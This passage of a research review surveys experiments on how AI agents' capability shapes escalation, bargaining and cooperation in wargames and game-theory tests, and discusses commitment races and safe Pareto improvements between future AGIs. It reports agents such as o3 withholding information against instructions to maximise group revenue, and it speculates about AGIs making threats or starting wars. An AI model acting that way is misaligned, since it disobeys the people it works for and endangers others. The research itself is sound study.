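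In the same game, calling every member of the team a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath had no detectable effect on the models' actions. Elbaum and Panter's instruction may have worked better because it gave the model a task to carry out before acting, whereas a character description leaves the model to work out what that person would do.

Some models escalated more when told the stakes were higher. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. Contest theory also predicts more escalation when there is more to lose by giving way, but the mention of a nuclear strike, rather than the higher stakes, could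 have caused the change.

The language of the instructions can also affect how far models escalate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes an experiment in which nine models faced the last round of a contest over an imaginary resource. Each model saw the same history of nine escalating rounds and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 launched nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Launching was always the best move under the rules because it eliminated the opponent and ended the game. A model better at finding winning moves would therefore launch more often, unless something else held it back.

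### The referee and the rules

In a wargame, a referee decides what happens after each move, and an AI model can fill this role. In the eight-country game, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of events for every model. Rivera and colleagues didn't expect this choice to matter much. Because the referee was the same each time, the choice of referee is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 escalated more than GPT-4 as a player. But if the referee described events as more threatening than they were, it could have made all the models more aggressive.

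*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much AI referees' rulings vary when they judge the same actions again. The exercise was about the aftermath of an AI security incident and did not measure escalation. Scripted players took 378 actions and stated each one's chance of success. A referee turned that chance into a target number, and a die roll decided whether the action succeeded. When the same referees judged the actions again with the die rolls unchanged, 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes changed if the referees set targets freely, compared with 3 to 6 per cent if they started from a rulebook's target and adjusted it.

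These changes can be hard to notice. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a crisis with real opponents. If a referee ruled that a blockade had failed, the state that ordered it might try something more forceful on the next turn. Two models could then reach very different levels of conflict partly because of one early ruling.

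Payne attributes escalation to the models themselves, Panda and Reddie to their training text, and League and Dawson to the goals a game sets. The experiments that varied the instructions partly support League and Dawson, since adding a few words more than halved one model's escalation score. But goals can't fully explain escalation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently when given the same ones.

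League and Dawson warn that running the same model many times won't reveal its bias, because the bias affects every run in the same way. The nuclear benchmark's 380,000 responses can show precisely what the eight models recommend, but not whether the recommendations are too aggressive. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, historical cases and the best strategies calculated using game theory.

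Besides their study of goals and moves, League and Dawson propose looking for the point at which models stop reasoning about a crisis and start repeating history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history might look restrained in a copy of the Cuban missile crisis and reckless in a copy of July 1914, even if its judgement was the same in both. They would test for this by starting with accurate historical scenarios and gradually changing the details. They would then repeat both studies with several models to see which findings apply to all of them.

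### Does any test isolate capability?

None of these tests isolates the effect of capability. The two Llama models come closest because they differ mainly in size, but they answered separate questions and faced no opponent. A better test would put several sizes of one model family through the same crisis, with the same training method, instructions and referee.

It would also need to record what each side gained and lost. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game didn't measure whether countries achieved any goals other than controlling escalation. A country could get an excellent score by giving its rivals whatever they wanted, so the score doesn't show whether a model settled its disputes skilfully or let the other countries win.

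## What changes when the capability of competing agents is varied?

Crisis simulations are slow and complicated, and most compare only a handful of models. In simpler games, such as dividing a set of items or paying into a shared fund, researchers can run dozens of models thousands of times. Researchers measure capability in different ways, such as by a model's public rating, its number of parameters, its release date or whether it reasons at length before answering. These measures sometimes rank models differently, and studies sometimes reach different results.

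### Bargaining for a larger total and a larger share

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Their agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided together which public projects to fund. The experiments varied the agents' capability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how strongly their interests clashed.

These invented figures for two fishing crews dividing gear show how stronger agents could raise the total gain while taking more from weaker ones.

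| Negotiators | Total gain | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| First strong, second weak | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Both strong | 96 | 48 | 48 |

Both crews benefit when both negotiators become more capable. If only one does, the other crew ends up worse off than when both negotiators were weak, even though the combined total grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent can leave someone worse off. The shift from fair to exploitative play happened within the capability range of today's leading models.

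Zhang and colleagues measured exploitation by comparing each result with a fair benchmark. For items and treaties they used the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the crews can split a total of 90 however they like, the solution is 45 each, because 45 × 45 is more than 60 × 30 or the product of any other split. For public projects, each agent pays under the benchmark according to how much it values the project.

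The results for treaties are hard to interpret. In Zhang's April 2026 thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and treaties. The later conference version describes treaty bargaining as the game that absorbs capability gaps most stably. Both could be true if stronger agents took more than a fair share in treaty bargaining but their excess share barely grew as the capability gap widened.

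Zhang and colleagues found that results no longer improved steadily with capability when the agents' interests clashed strongly. Interests also clash strongly in a contest over a resource that only one side can have, so the gains from capability in friendlier negotiations may not carry over to it. Letting models reason more didn't reliably improve their bargaining either.

Larger gains do not necessarily mean quicker settlement, and a stronger model that finds better terms could still do badly if it takes too long to find them. Before any discount for delay, the agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lost little, mostly by agreeing on slightly poor terms. Once delay reduced the value of a deal, their rounds of rejected offers brought the loss to 33.8 per cent of the gains available. The loss was 25.3 per cent when each round of delay cut the deal's value by 10 per cent for both sides, and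 38.8 per cent when it cut the value by 60 per cent for the buyer and 10 per cent for the seller.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) goes further and argues that improving models' general capabilities won't be enough to make negotiated outcomes rational and fair.

### Why defecting is not the same as escalating

Most other experiments that compare models use social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if all do, they end up worse off than if all had cooperated. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

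Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and escalating in the Hawk-Dove game are both the more aggressive of two options, but the best reply to an aggressive rival differs between the games. The table compares the two games for V = 1 and D = 2.

| Rival's move | Best reply in the prisoner's dilemma | Best reply in Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates or displays | Defect (5 instead of 3) | Escalate (1 instead of 0.5) |
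| Defects or escalates | Defect (1 instead of 0) | Give way (0 instead of −0.5) |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best to defect whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by judging the rival accurately. In Hawk-Dove, the best move depends on the rival, so good judgement can end a contest early. The games also differ when only one agent acts aggressively. In Hawk-Dove, the other agent gives way and the contest is settled without injury, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, the defector exploits the cooperator.

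Defecting doesn't have to be dangerous, either. An agent that pays nothing into a shared fund leaves the others poorer, but it hasn't escalated the conflict.

Hawk-Dove becomes a prisoner's dilemma when fighting does little damage. If D falls to 0.5, an agent that meets an escalating rival gets 0.25 by fighting back and zero by leaving. Escalating is then the best reply whatever the rival does.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the largest comparison of models across different kinds of game, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. A model's rate of cooperation in social dilemmas was a poor guide to how hard it would bargain, which supports considering different kinds of game separately. Cooperation rates in the dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When models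 bargained with each other, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, and the more cooperative models did not demand less.

Some dilemmas are worded like contests. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose each round between "attack" and "do nothing", and an attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's outcomes were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack and being peaceful when attacked, which is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. The agents had no strengths to compare, and 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version began in the first round, before either side could learn anything about the other.

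### Do models that reason more share less?

The public goods game is a dilemma for larger groups. In one version, each agent can keep 1 point or contribute it to a fund that is doubled and divided equally among all the agents. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But an agent gets back only half a point from its own contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 points in a group of 64. An agent that works this out and cares only about its own score will contribute nothing.

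Models that reason at length before answering seem especially likely to free-ride. In a public goods game with 20 tokens per round, Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason in this way, contributed about 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group where they couldn't. Llama chose the group with punishments and rewards up to 99 per cent of the time, and o1-mini chose it 28 per cent of the time.

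The two models came from different companies and differed in much more than how long they reasoned, so greater capability may not be what made cooperation worse. Llama's generosity also depended on the game. In Affonso's dilemmas, the same model cooperated after only 14 per cent of its opponent's cooperative moves and, oddly, after 22 per cent of its opponent's defections.

Other comparisons are mixed. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which a group must contribute for a while before anyone gets a return. Qwen2.5-7B, chosen as the stronger reasoner, tended to free-ride and its groups stagnated, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference comes from how they reason or how their developers trained them. Promises of exact amounts helped the agents much more than vague appeals did.

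Reasoning can help a model find the selfish move without leading the model to choose it. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that o1-mini and o3-mini acted selfishly by default, as did the small Qwen2.5-7B. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, consistently acted for the good of the group, even when that left it worse off.

A model's goals also depend on its user. Willis, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (February 2026) that when agents put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones. A model that follows selfish instructions better would produce this result even if it were no more selfish by nature.

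One reason not to rely heavily on that comparison is that the study's May workshop version no longer includes it. Willis and colleagues instead compared three small current models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three dilemmas and then turned them into computer code. Of the 9,216 strategies, half were for users who wanted to benefit the group and half were for selfish users.

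Groups did worse as the share of selfish strategies grew, and how much worse depended on the model. In the public goods game, all-selfish groups using GPT's strategies did almost as badly as possible, while those using Gemini's still did fairly well. But Gemini's strategies for unselfish users were the least cooperative of the three models'.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the choices of more successful users. In the public goods game, users ended up with 65 per cent of the possible gains in groups of four, but only 4 per cent in groups of 64, where selfish users took over. The models were the same in both cases, so a change in group size alone could cause a drop this large.

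### Newer models move in both directions

In Affonso's results, cooperation changed in opposite directions across successive small models from OpenAI and Google. Release dates are a rough measure of capability, because a company's new models usually outperform its old ones. If capability determined cooperation, both companies' models should have changed in the same direction.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
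|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning did.

Within some companies, larger models seemed to cooperate more than smaller ones. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini. But the larger models played only against simple fixed strategies, once per combination, while the smaller models also played against each other. Some of the difference may be due to the opponents, because a model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do.

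In Chupilkin's attack game, the larger of two OpenAI models was more aggressive. Across four versions of the game, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 75 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's. In the version with a known last round, all of every model's games ended in an attack. Across the other three versions, the figures were 95 and 67 per cent. GPT-5 often reasoned, correctly, that attacking would protect it from the worst outcome.

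When the agents could send messages, GPT-5 was also the only model that often proposed rules for keeping the peace, such as announcing any attack a round ahead. The game had no way to make an agent follow a rule it had proposed. GPT-5 made such proposals in 29 per cent of its messages, but openly argued for attacking in 49 per cent. Greater capability may have helped it do both.

Foresight can make cooperation harder when agents know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both agents should defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same argument works backwards to the first round. In Chupilkin's games, telling agents that there were exactly ten rounds raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 65 to 100 per cent, and three quarters of the attacks came in the first round. Gemini wrote out the whole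 argument step by step.

Not all of Affonso's models followed the argument that far. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, when its opponent could no longer punish it for defecting. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Over a whole game, Gemini played much more like Claude than like GPT-5 Nano, but an opponent that cooperated with it in the last round would have lost out.

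### How long the game will last

Whether foresight favours cooperation depends on how likely the game is to continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* by varying both the models' capability and the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. The basic models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the advanced ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are now old.

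One of the ten fixed strategies in the tournaments was to cooperate until the first defection and then defect for the rest of the match. Against an opponent using this strategy, with the usual payoffs and ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, an agent's expected total is as follows.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average length | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 30 points | 14 points |
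| 25% | 4 rounds | 12 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 4 points | 5.3 points |

An agent that understood how match length affects the incentive to cooperate would cooperate in the longer matches and defect in the shortest. Greater capability could therefore raise cooperation in a tournament with long matches and lower it in one with very short matches. Cooperating in every match, however short, would suggest kindness more than strategic skill.

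Payne and Alloui-Cros had 24 agents play each other in each phase, and successful strategies gained copies in the next. The advanced models generally did better than the basic ones, but doing well didn't require a particular style of play. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to changing conditions, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did badly against hostile opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's agent and all but one of its other rivals. The researchers ran each combination of capability and match length only once, and they instructed every model to maximise its own score.

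Before LLMs, research on learning agents had found that the effect of capability depends on the game. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks of different sizes by trial and error. In the game Gathering, agents collected apples and could fire a beam that removed a rival for a while. Larger networks fired more. In Wolfpack, two hunters earned more by catching their prey together, and larger networks hunted together more. This is probably because aiming at a moving rival and coordinating a hunt are both harder to learn than acting alone. Gathering is closer to a contest than most social dilemmas, because the agents could harm each other to get a limited resource.

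### When helping costs nothing

A model may fail to cooperate in a dilemma because it understood the incentives. To rule out this explanation, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for a piece, and the holder could send it and keep its own copy. Each agent's instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

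A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight LLMs completed between 6 and 79 per cent as many. Their LMArena ratings had almost no relationship with their results (r = 0.16, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Some weaker models did much better than stronger ones. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

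Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, which tested their willingness to help. In the other, software answered every request, which tested whether the models were competent enough to ask for the right pieces and submit the finished tasks. The table gives results for five of the models as a percentage of the simple program's output.

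| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents could do the work once they had the information, but they often didn't send it to each other. GPT-4.1-mini had trouble with both sharing information and doing the work. Yadav and colleagues read the models' private notes as suggesting that the weak performers were deliberately withholding information, although such notes may be justifications rather than the models' actual reasons.

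In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, so it was clearly cooperating. Automating the requests should have given it more opportunities to help, but its output fell by two thirds. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, in which case the automated test overstates how much it normally withholds.

Free-riding can't explain why agents withheld information when they gained nothing by it. They were failing to follow their instructions, perhaps because they treated the game as a competition. Giving senders a small bonus helped the models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled to carry out the task. All ten agents in a game were copies of one model, so the experiment compares levels of capability across games but doesn't test agents of different capability in the same game.

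### Chicken, waiting and bidding

The game of Chicken comes closest to a direct test of when agents give way. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The game has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, with a crash in place of an injury from fighting.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play single rounds of Chicken, 300 times per pairing. A score of 0 means the model crashed every time, and 100 means it always went straight while its opponent swerved.

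| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 87.5 (3 billion) | 69.6 (8 billion) | 87.3 (30 billion) |
| Mistral | 86.4 (3 billion) | 84.2 (12 billion) | 82.2 (24 billion) |
| Llama | 77.1 (8 billion) | – | 69.9 (70 billion) |
| Qwen | 72.0 (9 billion) | – | 83.7 (35 billion) |

The smallest and largest Granite models always swerved, but the middle one went straight 96 per cent of the time. Always swerving earned about 87 points, so a model that scored much lower must have crashed in some games. The middle model's score implies that it crashed in roughly three games out of ten.

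If crashes also explain the other low scores, larger models were more reckless in the Llama and Mistral families and less reckless in the Qwen family, while Granite shows no trend. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama and Mistral models differ in version or product line as well as size. Still, it doesn't support the idea that larger models reliably give way either more or less often than smaller ones.

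Affonso's models were more cautious. In repeated Chicken, 20 of the 25 went straight in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds. A population of such models would have few crashes, but one agent that always went straight would win nearly every time. A rival could exploit that caution, much like GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended nuclear crises.

Neither experiment can show whether agents that are good at judging an opponent's fighting ability settle sooner. Mammadli and colleagues' models knew nothing about their opponents. Affonso's models could learn from earlier rounds, but no driver had a better car, so there was no difference in fighting ability to discover.

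The war of attrition would be a better test because it measures when an agent quits. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), LLM agents tended to end this game early even without special training, though they held out longer when conditions changed during the game. This suggests that LLMs don't automatically get stuck in long standoffs, but it isn't evidence that stronger models quit sooner than weaker ones.

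In the dollar auction, two bidders take turns raising their bids for a prize, and both must pay even though only one wins. A bidder that has already bid more than the prize is worth may still continue, because one more bid could win back some of the money. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) shows that it is stable for one bidder always to stop and the other always to continue, as in a war of attrition with clear roles. The bidders can't work out from the rules alone which of them should stop.

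No published experiment seems to have had weaker and stronger LLMs play the war of attrition or the dollar auction against each other. A useful experiment would give the bidders different budgets and imperfect evidence of each other's budgets. If better judgement shortens contests, stronger models with the smaller budget should drop out earlier than weaker models in the same position, and the difference should be largest when the budgets are far apart.

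## Can more capable agents make deals that weaker ones cannot?

An agent can end a contest by giving way, but a deal often leaves both sides better off. In Fearon's model, rivals fight because they have private information about strength or resolve, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Very capable AI agents might overcome both obstacles. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

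Two highly capable agents could copy themselves and let each other inspect the copies, until each knew how strong the other was and what it had committed to do. They could make an agreement binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, an arrangement Clifton and his co-authors call a "value handshake".

In the earlier example, A would win a war over a territory with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If both could verify these figures and bind themselves to a deal, they could split the territory 0.6 to 0.4 and each avoid the 0.1 loss. Binding promises would also help when one side is growing stronger, because that side could promise not to use its later strength to demand more.

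For capable agents to avoid fighting in this way, several things have to be true:

- Both agents prefer some deal to a fight.
- Each can prove its strength and resolve, and is willing to.
- Each can bind itself to a deal.
- They can settle on the same deal before either does something irreversible.

### Agents that gain from a rival's losses

An agent would have no reason to make a deal if it cared only about harming its rival, or if it preferred punishing its rival forever to accepting any settlement other than its favourite. Clifton and colleagues think such extremes are unlikely, but milder spite also makes deals harder.

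Suppose that A and B each count a loss to the other as a gain half as large for themselves. A will then accept no less than 0.57 of the territory, and B will concede at most 0.63. Without spite the range was 0.5 to 0.7, so spite removes two thirds of the room for a deal. If each cared as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, there would be no room left.

Developers could accidentally train agents to be spiteful. If training favours agents that score well relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. Greater capability would only make such an agent better at hurting its opponents.

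### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest have a reason to do so, because it gets them better terms. Rivals then assume that any agent that stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest prove their strength too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the weakest have nothing to gain by proving theirs.

Unravelling can fail if proving strength also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which A makes a final offer without knowing whether B is strong. In the adapted version, B also has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack if it has to guess. Inspectors measuring B's strength would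 also find the weak point.

With the earlier figures, a strong B gets 0.6 from war. If it let the inspectors in, A would offer it exactly 0.6 and then attack the weak point. B therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights, even though it could have proved its strength.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, an agent reveals its private information only to a rival that has already committed not to misuse it. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's program. If both programs are written to share information and carry out the same agreement, they do so. If one isn't, the other withholds its information and punishes that agent. They prove that any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each agent expects to do at least as well as it could while being punished. They don't prove that the agents would agree on which of these outcomes to pursue.

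Programs that check each other could go on checking forever. To prevent this, each program has a small chance, ε, of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but in their construction it gains at most

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent of u.

In practice, an agent would also have to prove that the program it has shared is the one that controls it, and sharing the program might expose the agent's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but send out only permitted information. If a copy tried to send anything more, the box would delete everything inside. They acknowledged in 2023 that no AI system or human institution had the transparency and commitment abilities their scheme requires. The scheme is especially difficult to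 use with neural networks, because agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers have coordinated.

Clifton and colleagues add that the order in which AGIs gain abilities matters. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Building a more transparent successor could also take so long that an agent falls dangerously behind. Even much later, some agents might be so complex that a rival could only learn how willing they are to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

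If an agent's commitments become only somewhat more credible, matters could get worse, because the agent may make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

### The race to commit first

Agents that can prove their claims perfectly and make unbreakable promises still have to choose a deal. If A commits, before B has done anything, to accept no less than 0.69 of the territory, B's best reply is to agree, because the remaining 0.31 is slightly more than it could expect from war. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of committing first gives agents a reason to do so as early as possible, before they understand their rivals.

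The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives these payoffs for the driver on the left.

| | Rival dares | Rival swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9 | 5 |
| **Swerve** | 1 | 3 |

If neither driver can commit, the stable mixture is for each to dare one time in six. They then crash in one game in 36 and average 2.67 each. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel first, the rival's best reply is to swerve, so the first driver gets 5 and the rival gets 1.

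Now let both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the rival has committed, and otherwise they play the ordinary game. If a rival commits with probability r, committing and waiting are equally good when

−9r + 5(1 − r) = r + 2.67(1 − r),

which gives r = 0.19. Crashes rise from 2.8 to 5.4 per cent of games, and the average payoff falls to 2.35. Both drivers would be better off if neither could commit, but a driver who gave up this power alone would get only 1 against a rival who kept it.

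Kokotajlo explains that an agent can commit "first" without acting earlier in time, as long as its rival knows about the commitment when making its own choice. Good judgement can therefore be a disadvantage, because a rival gains most by committing against an agent that is sure to notice. The agent with better judgement then gets the worse deal, though the contest still ends without a crash.

Agents could go to war because both are trying not to be bullied. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each bind themselves to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. For example, two fishing crews might have to divide 100 boxes of fish when one has room for only 60. The Nash bargaining solution gives each crew 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have received, gives 62.5 to the crew with more room and 37.5 to the other. If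 each crew has bound itself to fight for its share under the rule that favours it, they demand 112.5 boxes in total.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent that foresees this might not wait, because each agent gains individually by committing sooner, when it knows less, even though all would gain from learning more first. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but he points out that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. Still, he wasn't certain that the problem would be serious.

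An agent could also refuse to give way to anyone who commits early, so that rivals would gain nothing by committing first. But this works only if the rival knows about the refusal before it commits. Otherwise both sides are committed to not giving way, and they end up in conflict.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author then claimed instead that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

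Clifton and colleagues suggest adding a fallback to each commitment, so that if the agents' demands clash, they bargain again under other rules before they fight. Their positions under those rules could clash too, so a fallback reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

### Replacing the fight with something cheaper

Agents that can't rule out incompatible demands could still agree in advance on what happens when demands clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of AIs that bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If A has the same 0.6 chance of winning the simulated war as a real one, it expects 0.6 of the territory if talks fail instead of 0.5, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3. The arrangement makes both better off if talks fail and neither worse off if they succeed,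 so they don't need to agree on how likely failure is.

An arrangement of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves every agent at least as well off however the original contest would have gone. It depends on the agents making the same demands as before, so they have to bargain as though failed talks would still lead to a real war. Otherwise they might demand more, just as agents in the Hawk-Dove game escalate more when injuries do less harm.

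*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to arrange this. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, a country that demands the desert sends its army. In the replacement game, it sends only its leader, but both countries tell their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The countries could do this by tying the representatives' pay to the values in the third column.

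| Demands | Payoffs in the original game | Values the representatives use in the replacement | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3 each (war) | −3 each | 1 each |
| One | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play both games the same way, because their incentives are the same in both. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so one dispute in 16 leads to war. Replacing those wars raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain would be larger if the representatives were more aggressive.

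Each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an undefended rival. The arrangement therefore still requires binding commitments that both sides can check.

In Chicken, a driver who expects the rival to swerve will refuse to toss a coin to decide who swerves, because the toss would give each driver 3 on average and the driver expects 5 from driving straight. Drivers also have a reason to claim that they expect the rival to swerve even when they don't.

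Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way around the disagreement for drivers who can make binding payments. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both then swerve whatever they wrote, for a combined payoff of 6, and make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the written choices would have given. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, so together they owe 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this payment beforehand. An outsider who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six expects to collect the 24 one time in 36, and so would pay up to 0.67 for that right. The drivers split that price, which raises their average payoff from 2.67 to 3.

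Agents may still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, so they again face the problem of choosing a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments in randomly generated games made such improvements available more often but tended to make choosing between them harder.

An agent might also demand more because it knows that a breakdown will do little harm, so its rival needs some assurance that it won't. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far safe Pareto improvements can reduce failures to coordinate in games like Chicken. DiGiovanni notes that in this framework, an agent must be able to verify how its rival would have acted if the agent itself had behaved differently. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that a hasty early commitment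 could rule them out. In April 2026, he described the models of the time as mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements.

### Do current models use contracts and mediators?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs use binding deals when the rules of a game provide them. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points.

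The agents played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

The researchers added four kinds of mechanism to these games:

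- **Repetition:** an agent keeps the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** an agent gets a new partner each round and sees that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** a third party plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see.
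- **Contracts:** agents agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a plan or a contract, and the agents then voted on the proposals.

A simple contract can solve the agents' prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. If the contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

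In the table, 0 is what agents would earn if everyone defected, and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users kept switching to better-performing models.

| Mechanism | Average of all six | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | GPT-4o | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
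| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.26 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

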